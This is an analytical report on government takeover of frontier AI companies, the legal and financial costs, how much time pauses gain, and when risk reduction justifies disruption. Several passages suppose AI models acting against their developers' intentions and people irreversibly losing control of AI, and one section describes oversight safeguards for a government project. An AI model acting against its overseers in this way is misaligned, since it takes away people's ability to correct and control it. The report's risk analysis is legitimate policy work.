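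Trump said on June 5 that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). By July, OpenAI was in early talks about a plan for leading AI companies to each give 5 percent of their shares to a public fund. OpenAI's 5 percent would have been worth about $42.6 billion (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake*, 2026), and the plan would probably have needed an act of Congress.

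The first day would probably look like this at each level of control.

| Measure | Who directs research | Who may work there | Who may buy the service | Who pays for computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority contract | The company | No change, except clearances for secret work | Everyone, but the government comes first | The company, helped by government fees |
| License or export order | The company, within the license | Foreign staff may lose access | Approved customers | The company, from lower revenue |
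| 5 percent stake without votes | The company | No change | No change | The company |
| 50 percent stake with votes | The company, subject to a government veto | No change at first | No change at first | The company, if investors stay |
| Full ownership | Officials | People whom officials approve | Customers whom officials approve | The Treasury |

More government ownership does not always mean more disruption. The June 2026 directive cut off Anthropic's foreign staff and customers within hours, although the government owned none of the company. A government that received half the shares might change little for months.

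One exception to that slow start is that the Sanders bill would make companies with both AI and other businesses split them up, so that the public would own half of the AI part only. Google would have to divide data centers, staff and contracts that now serve several products. That work could easily be the bill's largest transition cost.

### Whether the researchers would stay

jhallard (2026), in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a blog post by someone who spent a few years at such a laboratory, calls these companies "fickle and temperamental beasts" and contrasts them with steel foundries. A foundry's equipment is hard to move. Much of the knowledge of how to train a frontier model is in the heads of people who can resign.

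Some researchers could not stay even if they wanted to. The government normally gives security clearances only to American citizens, and checking a new applicant can take months. If a takeover made all frontier research secret on the first day, many foreign researchers and most uncleared Americans would have to stop work. Officials could avoid some of this disruption by phasing in the clearance requirement or making exceptions. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project in 1942.

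Pay would be another problem. Salaries on the main federal pay scale stop at just under $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers earn many times that, largely in shares. If the government bought the company at full price, employees would have cash for their shares and less reason to stay. If it paid too little, they would lose much of their promised pay and might leave in anger. Contractors can pay more than the federal scale allows, so the simplest remedy is to keep the company as a contractor that runs the work for the state, as General Electric and Union Carbide did at government nuclear plants.

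Federal purchasing rules would also slow the work. Agencies normally have to invite competing bids, and a losing bidder can delay a contract by up to 100 days by filing a protest. Officials can override these rules for urgent or national security reasons, so the delay should be modest if they prepare the exceptions in advance.

It is hard to guess how many people would leave on principle. Some would refuse to work on weapons or surveillance, the two uses that Anthropic tried to rule out in its dispute with the Pentagon. Others already object to how private companies behave. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Researchers who share that view might prefer a public project if they expected it to be more careful.

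### Investors and foreign customers

Investors could pull back long before a takeover. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance each year that the government will take half of a company without paying. On average they would lose 5 percent of their money a year, so they would demand a return about 5 percentage points higher. If they previously wanted 10 percent, they would now want 15 percent and would turn down a data center they expected to return 12 percent. The prospect of a takeover would then have stopped the data center from being built, even if Congress never approved one.

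Sanders's plan would also compete with data centers for cash. The government would initially pay out 5 percent of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion from a $7 trillion fund. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay their shareholders a total of $700 billion a year, almost as much as the five hyperscalers are expected to invest in 2026. Many AI companies make no profit, as Sanders acknowledged, so the early payments would probably be far smaller than planned, or the companies would have much less to spend on computing.

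If the government took full ownership of an AI company, the Treasury would have to replace its private funding. Congress usually approves spending one year at a time, often late, while contracts for chips and power run for years. Unless Congress approved several years of money in advance, suppliers might charge more or sell to someone else.

The government can already block foreign purchases of sensitive companies, limit foreign ownership, or restrict foreign shareholders' votes and access to information. If it forced foreign funds to sell their AI shares quickly, the buyers would gain much of what the funds lost. The net loss would be the future foreign investment that the sales deterred. Customers abroad might also worry that the US government could read their data or cut them off again. Bostrom expects rival countries to have more reason to build their own AI if the United States nationalizes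 the technology, because they could no longer share in its profits or vote as shareholders.

### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". Sanders calls his measure a tax, but the law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that the label does not matter. If it did matter, the government could take half of anyone's house and call that a tax. Supporters could answer that Congress has very broad power to tax, and Somin accepts that the line between a tax and a taking is sometimes unclear. His argument still seems strong, because ordinary taxes raise money and do not give the government votes on how a business is run. If the courts agreed with him, taxpayers would owe about $7 trillion,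 more than the federal government collects in a year.

In 1918, Congress compensated railroads based on their average operating income over three years. That formula would fail badly for a temporary takeover of an AI company. Suppose Halden AI, the invented company from the earlier example, is now worth $1.2 trillion. This is plausible, since investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at even more in May. If Halden lost $6 billion, lost $9 billion and then earned $3 billion over the past three years, its average is a loss of $4 billion a year, so the formula would give its owners nothing.

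| Basis of payment | Amount owed |
|---|---|
| Two years of control, at the three-year average of operating income | $0 |
| Two years of control, at the latest year's operating income | $6 billion |
| Two years of control, at 8 percent of market value a year | $192 billion |
| Permanent purchase at market value | $1.2 trillion |

The amounts differ so much because nearly all of Halden's value comes from the future profits that investors expect. Courts usually award the market price for property that the government keeps and a fair rent for property that it borrows. They can also include the value of a business's customers. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the owner of an Omaha laundry that the Army had taken over during World War II could claim for the lost value of its delivery routes as well as rent for the plant. But nobody rents out a whole frontier AI company, so a court would have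 no market rent to copy, and the 8 percent in the table is an assumption.

The valuation date would matter almost as much as the method. If rumors of a takeover cut Halden's value by 30 percent, a government that paid the lower price would save $360 billion. Courts try to ignore changes that the government's own plan caused, but a share price can fall for several reasons at once, as Nvidia's did in autumn 2026, and experts would struggle to separate them. Gradual control could also lower the purchase price, because a lawful limit on Halden's customers in one year would reduce its market value in the next.

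The government's payment for the company is a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders. The transition costs are the lawsuits, the work and investment people give up because of higher taxes, and the decisions managers postpone until they know who will own the company.

Companies may also claim compensation for smaller intrusions. xAI argued that a California law requiring it to disclose information about its training data took its trade secrets without payment. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a federal court refused in March 2026 to block the law because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any real secret. The company appealed.

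### What the Defense Production Act allows

Officials would probably use the Defense Production Act of 1950 first. It lets the president put government contracts ahead of other orders and require companies to accept them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It also lets the government pay companies to expand production. The original act let the president requisition property too, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The act therefore gives the president no clear authority to seize an AI company, and trying to do so without Congress would be risky because the Supreme Court rejected Truman's steel seizure.

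In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the result would depend on what the government demanded. The government could clearly get priority for the service Anthropic already sells. It is less clear whether it could demand Claude without the contract terms that ban certain uses. The Pentagon could argue that this would be the same model under different terms, while Anthropic could argue that a Claude without limits is a product it doesn't sell to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording slightly favors the government.

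An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder for the government to defend. The retrained model would look like a new product, and the act does not clearly let the government demand one. Anthropic could also argue that choosing how a model behaves is a form of speech. Because refusal can be a crime, a company that objected would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. The threat of an order may be enough to win concessions without a ruling.

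The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the government might direct so much computing power to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would have much the same effect as nationalization without a change of ownership. But lawyers dispute whether it would work, and presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War.

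It is also doubtful that the act lets the government take shares. Lawfare reports that the act does not mention equity, and that a Pentagon official could not tell senators when they would get a legal justification for the department's stakes in companies. The act also needs regular renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives September 30, 2026 as the expiry date for all but a few permanent provisions. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced new spending under the act eight days after that date, so at least the part that covers such spending was still in use.

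These limits apply to a president acting alone. As jhallard points out, a government that is worried enough can change the law, and Congress did so quickly in 1918.

### The case for a takeover

Security is the most practical reason for a takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by RAND, a policy institute, that private companies may need the government's help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights. But the government can give that help without owning the companies, as it does with defense contractors. A takeover would improve security mainly where a company refused the help or could not afford to follow the government's advice.

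A single project might also end the race between American companies, in which any developer that stops to test its safeguards risks losing its lead. Bostrom, who opposes nationalization, concedes that one closely coordinated project may be safer if AI could become much more capable than people and act against their wishes. He replies that the government could license a single private company instead. Neither arrangement would end the race with China. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress called for a program like the Manhattan Project to win that race, which Barnett and Scher consider extremely dangerous. Merging the laboratories would make a slowdown easier only if the government wanted one.

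Other supporters care most about who decides. Ackerman, a journalist, argues that a few rich owners should not control a technology that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, thinks has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) describes how the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett have argued for nationalizing parts of the industry. Somin answers that any such power will pass to whoever wins the next election, and he asks Sanders's supporters whether they would trust Trump with it. The bipartisan list of nominees in Sanders's bill partly meets this objection, but the president would still choose from it.

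### The case against

Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that under state ownership, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support. He argues that this would weaken competition, which is the main way of finding out which ideas work. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, and he objects to small government stakes for the same reasons he objects to full ownership. Khanna similarly wants the state to act as a referee. The best reply is that only a few companies compete at the frontier anyway, and that people who fear a catastrophe may welcome slower innovation.

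The financial conflict of interest in partial ownership seems harder to address. Under Sanders's bill, the commission responsible for blocking harmful products would also own a 50% stake in the companies selling them. Blocking a profitable product would reduce the annual payments to the public, which would give the commission a reason to hold back that a regulator without shares doesn't have.

Bostrom's alternative would leave AI companies private, let people around the world buy their shares, and have the host government set safety rules. The government could still ban a dangerous product or halt development. Most staff, contracts and investors would stay, so the transition cost should be much lower than under a takeover. Bostrom also argues that this arrangement would be fairer, because an American state project would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the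 two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If Americans owned the project equally and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. His rough estimate for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. The gap is small, and it would matter little if the United States shared the benefits widely, because the coefficient measures only ownership.

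Bostrom admits that ordinary rule-making under his plan could not keep up with very fast progress, so he suggests placing officials inside the company or forming a public-private partnership. His model would then differ from soft nationalization mainly in who owns the profits.

The protections he suggests for investors could also make AI less safe. To discourage a seizure, a company might put data centers abroad, or give groups of foreign governments the power to switch off its American ones. The foreign data centers would be harder for the American government to shut down if a model became dangerous.

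### Safeguards for a single government project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts about how to make a centralized government AI project safer, but takes no position on whether the government should start one. The project's technical teams would have to report to its leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. Development would stop at fixed checkpoints until the teams had made a positive case that the next stage was safe.

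A board of technical experts would approve or reject the training of new models, and Congress would make the board's decisions legally binding. Internal auditors would check the project's work, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Other groups would follow foreign AI programs, develop ways to verify an international agreement and set limits on using AI to automate the research. Employees who disagreed with a decision could dissent anonymously through a formal process in which someone else would argue their case.

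Warnings would also need to reach the top quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959 for urgent threats. In its first year, the system cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Secrecy is the main threat to these safeguards. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Truman, as vice president, did not learn of it until Roosevelt died. A board cannot restrain a project if officials withhold test results, so board members would need clearances and direct access to the technical staff before the project began. Otherwise the government would have to either delay the work while it vetted them or let training continue without a working board.

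## How much time does a pause gain once work restarts or moves elsewhere?

A government that stopped AI training for six months would probably delay a dangerous capability by less than six months. Researchers could continue any work that the pause allowed, computing power would keep growing, and rivals outside the pause would carry on. Suppose the leading developer would reach some capability in January 2028 and a rival would reach it in March. If only the leader stops for six months, the rival still gets there in March, so the pause delays the capability by two months.

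### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei, the company's CEO, says it wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

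The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, expects postponing one Anthropic pretraining run to make almost no difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. Its model gives a median delay of 2 to 3 days, assuming that Anthropic continues the rest of its research (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even a week would be only a sixth of the time the run was on hold.

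The effect is small partly because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining results and acknowledged that they would miss progress made outside pretraining (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Better training methods can also accumulate while a run waits, so the run achieves more once it starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this an "algorithmic overhang".

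The true effect could be even smaller. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. In that case, much of the delay would have happened without the decision.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right because Amodei compares six weeks with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while Lifland asks when dangerous AI will arrive. A company can give up a good part of its lead without changing that date much.

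A shorter wait that applies to every new model should gain more time. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median forecasts:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
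|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer wait in this forecast starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's latest model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can exceed the wait because each generation of models helps build the next, so lost time accumulates. The delay stays fairly short because researchers keep using the best model that has already finished its wait.

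In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September for slowing down so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and hoped to gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would gain less time than that. Lifland agrees, but this is weak confirmation because both analyses used the AI Futures Project's models.

### How a pause changes the risk

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how a pause affects both the timing of AI development and the chance of catastrophe. The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan takes both figures from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the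 US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. Many experts would put the risk much lower, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

The model works with a hazard, which is the rate per month at which catastrophe strikes if it has not happened yet:

**hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)**

Here h is the monthly hazard from the current model, which could act against its developers' intentions for as long as it exists. Moving to a stronger model adds a hazard of k per unit of capability gained, and v is the speed of those gains. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. H is the cumulative hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of 1.386.

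A pause reduces v to zero, which removes the danger of new steps while it lasts. But the company takes the same steps later, and the current model remains dangerous during the pause. If the company learns nothing about safety and then resumes at its old speed, the pause adds h times its length to H. At the start of Gan's scenario h is 0.00235 a month, so a 12-month pause would add 0.028 to H and raise the risk from 75 percent to almost 76 percent.

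That result assumes that computing power stays fixed. In Gan's main scenario it doubles every six months, and four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. A company that waits a year can therefore work about twice as fast when it resumes. It spends extra time with an early model that is fairly safe and less time with later models that are much more dangerous. For a pause that teaches nothing, the change in risk is:

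**change in H = L × h₀ − the sum, over all later capability levels, of h × T × C / (R + C)**

L is the length of the pause in months, and h₀ is the monthly danger of the model the company has when it stops. For each later level, T is the time the company would normally spend there, and R is its research capacity when it would normally reach that level, with capacity at the start of the scenario set to 1. C is how much research capacity grows during the pause.

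During a 12-month pause at the start, capacity grows from 1 to 2, so C is 1. At the level the company would normally reach in month 12, R is 2, so C / (R + C) is one third and the company passes that level in two-thirds of the usual time. Over all levels, these savings reduce H by 0.201. Waiting adds 0.028, so H falls by 0.173 overall, and the risk falls from 75 to about 70 percent.

The catch-up that lowers the risk also shortens the delay. The first new capability after the pause arrives a full 12 months late, but later ones arrive closer to their original dates. Gan's equations give the following delays for the last milestone, which would normally come in month 18.

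| Start of the pause | Delay from a 6-month pause | Delay from a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 2.4 months | 5.2 months |
| Month 12 | 4.4 months | 9.3 months |

A later pause gains more calendar time at the end, but the company has to wait with a more dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months. A 12-month pause in which nobody learns anything lowers the risk only if it starts before month 12.8, and starting later raises the risk.

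The time reduces risk far more if the company uses it for safety research. If the company moves its capability research computers to safety work for the first 12 months, then follows its original schedule a year late, the risk falls to 15 percent. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the company can match its original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half. It also keeps the full year of delay because it doesn't use the extra computing power to catch up.

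Starting a pause early is usually best in the model because new safety knowledge protects every later system. The best start date moves to month 9.2 if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later.

These large reductions depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, a value that fits the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan also assumes that the pause does not slow the growth of computing power, and that doubling the speed of AI development exactly doubles the danger from each month's new steps. If going faster also makes each individual step more dangerous, catching up could add more risk than it removes.

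### The overhang argument

Some people expect a pause to backfire mainly because AI development could catch up quickly afterward. Jeffrey Heninger describes this worry in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. If governments banned all progress in AI for five years, developers could train models on much better hardware as soon as the ban ended. Capabilities might quickly jump back to their old trend, leaving safety researchers less time to study each generation of models and society less time to adapt.

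Heninger searched several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies for this pattern. A clear case needed a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then unusually fast growth because the technology's main input had kept improving.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and once drivers could get them, the record rose extremely fast for two years. It still did not quite reach the old trend before pausing again. Fiber-optic cables caught up more convincingly, but their pause had a technical cause, since the next generation needed three improvements at once.

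Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields if they doubt that the technology has a future. A ban on AI development can also slow progress in advanced chips, because AI developers are among their largest buyers. Supporters of nuclear power, for comparison, hope that lighter rules would return construction costs to their 1960s level, but they don't expect costs to drop suddenly to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now.

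A reader's reply on the AI Impacts site points out that most technologies advance mainly through research on them, whereas AI may depend mostly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. If so, the other technologies are a poor guide to AI. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, adds the US navy between the world wars as a possible partial example. But no other great power's navy followed this pattern, and the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics.

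Heninger's reasons apply best to a long ban on all AI progress. In a six-month pause that covers only training, researchers would probably keep their jobs and companies would keep buying chips for inference, so an overhang would be more likely to form. It would also be smaller than after a long ban, because at Gan's growth rate computing power doubles in six months but grows about a thousandfold in five years. Even a complete catch-up would only return capabilities to where they would have been without the pause, so people would still have gained time before each capability arrived. The danger is that they would then have to deal with several new generations of models in quick succession.

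### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In bitcoin mining, computers compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. China had more bitcoin-mining computing power than any other country until its authorities cracked down in mid-2021. According to the news site Forkast, a blanket ban followed in September.

The Bitcoin network's total computing power fell to a low of 57 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second on June 27, 2021. By December 21 it had recovered to 194, almost its level before the ban, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). It set a record of 248 in February 2022. Much of the recovery came from miners who moved abroad, though growth elsewhere also contributed.

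| Country | Share of mining, August 2021 | Share of mining, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| China | 0% | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Canada | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Russia | 11.2% | 4.7% |

Kazakhstan was an early destination, but power cuts and an internet shutdown soon forced miners there to suspend work. The government then raised taxes on mining and began acting against unregistered miners. Some companies had paid to move and ended up somewhere worse.

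China's reported share of mining was zero in July and August and 22 percent in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many miners had never stopped and had used foreign internet connections to hide their location. By September they probably felt safe enough to use Chinese connections. Many worked at small, scattered sites with electricity from outside the public grid. The reported zero was therefore probably wrong, and estimates of how much computing the ban stopped are probably wrong too if they rely on it. China's share changed little between September and January, but the network was growing, so the hidden computing power rose from about 30 to 40 exahashes per second.

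Frontier training would be harder to move or hide than cryptocurrency mining, because its chips normally need very fast connections between them. A mining machine works almost independently and needs only electricity and a slow internet connection, so an owner can put a few in a shed. But an AI company that already had large data centers abroad could move its next training run fairly quickly. Smaller experiments, and much of the inference that helps with research, would be easier to spread across many sites.

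Leakage is more likely to come from foreign companies continuing with the computers they already have. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A two-year American pause might therefore gain only about one year before someone else moved past the paused models.

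People draw opposite conclusions from this short lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. They disagree largely about whether a pause would persuade China to slow down, a question that modeling one country's companies cannot settle.

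### The nuclear test moratorium

Rivals that pause together can still restart at different speeds. The United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons at the end of October 1958, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. The three governments were negotiating a permanent ban, but nothing required them to hold off testing until they agreed on one. The United States had rushed to finish its work, conducting 37 tests in the seven weeks before it stopped.

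Weapons research continued during the nuclear testing moratorium, but without full tests. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, carried out 35 experiments that released only tiny amounts of nuclear energy. France was outside the moratorium and tested its first bomb in February 1960. By then President Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first.

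Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later recalled objecting without success. The first test took place on September 1, and the Soviet Union had carried out 59 by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

The United States held its first underground test in Nevada two weeks after the Soviet restart, but it completed only ten by the end of the year, most of them small. It did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. Some of that delay was political, since President Kennedy did not announce his decision until March. Kennedy also blamed the difficulty of staying ready, saying that a large laboratory could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never happen while it waited for another country to break an agreement.

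The United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 244 nuclear tests in the 16 months after the 1958–61 testing moratorium ended, compared with 111 in all of 1958. Testing rebounded, although the number of tests is a poor measure of how much the weapons improved. Heninger's reasons for expecting a slow recovery did not apply, because both governments still wanted better weapons and had kept paying their laboratories. The moratorium did prevent nearly three years of tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, along with the fallout.

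An AI company would probably restart faster than the American test program did, because its engineers would still be running models for customers. But a company that secretly chose the end date could have its data, chips and training plan ready, while its rivals had moved people to other work. That would give every participant a reason to keep a team on standby, which costs money and makes an early restart easier. Anthropic has said a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories joined and could credibly show they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

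## When is the reduction in risk worth the disruption?

The time that a pause gains is useful only if it makes a catastrophe less likely, and by enough to justify the cost. An intervention passes this test when

**fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss avoided > transition cost + delay cost**

The break-even risk reduction is the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe that would justify the intervention. It equals the transition costs divided by the loss from a catastrophe. If the intervention comes with permanent rules, their lasting costs are added to the transition costs before dividing.

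### The calculation with numbers

Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone. US agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million, so preventing the deaths of 340 million Americans would be worth about $3.4 quadrillion. Suppose also that a halt costs $1 trillion, a round number equal to about 3 percent of a year's US GDP. The halt then breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.03 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 4.97 percent.

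Valuing every American's life at $10 million gives a total of $3.4 quadrillion, which is about 100 times US GDP and more than anyone could pay. The $10 million figure reflects what people give up to avoid small risks, so it becomes unreliable for large ones. A $1 trillion halt would cost each American about $2,900. At $10 million per life, a person would pay that much to remove a 0.03 percent chance of dying.

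In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person, more than a year of average US output per head. He notes that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent, though he doubts that 4 percent was the ideal amount.

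A catastrophe that killed one in ten Americans would raise the break-even figure to 0.3 percentage points. Counting foreigners would lower the figure. If the US government valued each of the world's other 7.9 billion people at only $1 million, a halt costing $1 trillion would break even at less than 0.01 points.

### Whether a halt lowers the risk at all

Whether a policy is worth the disruption depends on how much it would reduce the risk, not on how large the risk is. Someone could think that AI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and still expect a pause to achieve nothing, because rivals would carry on or because researchers would learn nothing useful during it.

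In Gan's model, an early 12-month pause removes about an eighth of the total risk even if nobody learns anything about safety. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent instead of Gan's 75 percent, the same proportion is about 0.6 percentage points, or 20 times the break-even amount. But a late pause can raise the risk, and the equation has no term for foreign rivals.

In a 2026 working paper on when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire besides leakage and a compute overhang. An exemption for national security might push AI work into the military. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. A takeover could also backfire if the government used the merged laboratories to race.

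Suppose a halt has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.5 points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by 0.6 points. On average it lowers the risk by 0.06 points, twice the break-even amount. If the possible increase is 0.8 points instead, the halt raises the risk on average, so it would be a mistake even if it cost nothing.

A pause is also only one way to reduce risk. Jones's model concerns spending on risk reduction in general. In the main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction over the next decade, money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent, but it is zero in a third of them. Spending stops being worthwhile if the initial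 risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if the money is a fifth as effective. If $1 trillion of safety research would remove more risk than a pause that costs $1 trillion, the research is the better choice even though the pause passes the break-even test.

### Lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. He writes that one could answer the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds it with "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

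Deaths during a pause count against it only if AI would otherwise have prevented them. About 3 million Americans die each year. Suppose a six-month pause delays medical advances by four months, and those advances would have prevented 5 percent of deaths in those four months. The delay then leads to 50,000 more deaths, valued at $500 billion, and raises the break-even reduction in risk from 0.03 to 0.04 percentage points. If the advances would have prevented half of all deaths, the delay leads to 500,000 more deaths and the break-even reduction is 0.18 percentage points.

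This comparison also works without putting a price on life. Since 50,000 people are 0.015 percent of the US population, a pause that lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.015 percentage points saves more Americans on average than die because of the delay.

The number of deaths that AI could prevent soon is very uncertain. Bostrom expects little immediate effect from systems just short of superintelligence, because new treatments need long clinical trials. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, a short pause in AI training might hardly delay them. Most people who die are old, so ordinary medicine would give them fewer extra years than the $10 million figure is based on. But if AI could make old people young again, the loss from each death during the delay would be far greater than $10 million.

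### Bostrom's surgery patient

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that with it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. Launching immediately raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below 97 percent. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the limit would drop to 33 percent.

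These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, so they are no argument against a pause. Bostrom therefore also works out how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best launch time is

**t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]**

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the result is negative, waiting doesn't pay. The formula gives these waiting times:

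| Risk today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting may not be worthwhile if the risk falls slowly, and only a short wait is needed if it falls quickly. For a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, discounting future years by 3 percent lengthens the worthwhile wait from 8 months to 2.6 years.

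By the same formula, another year of waiting at a 20 percent risk breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 1.9 points. This is far more than in the money calculation, because everyone who dies while waiting loses 1,400 years instead of a few decades. But Bostrom's constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year is too high for short delays. It produces the right average lifespan, yet the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. With that rate, the required reduction is about 0.5 points, and the best waits are longer than those in the table.

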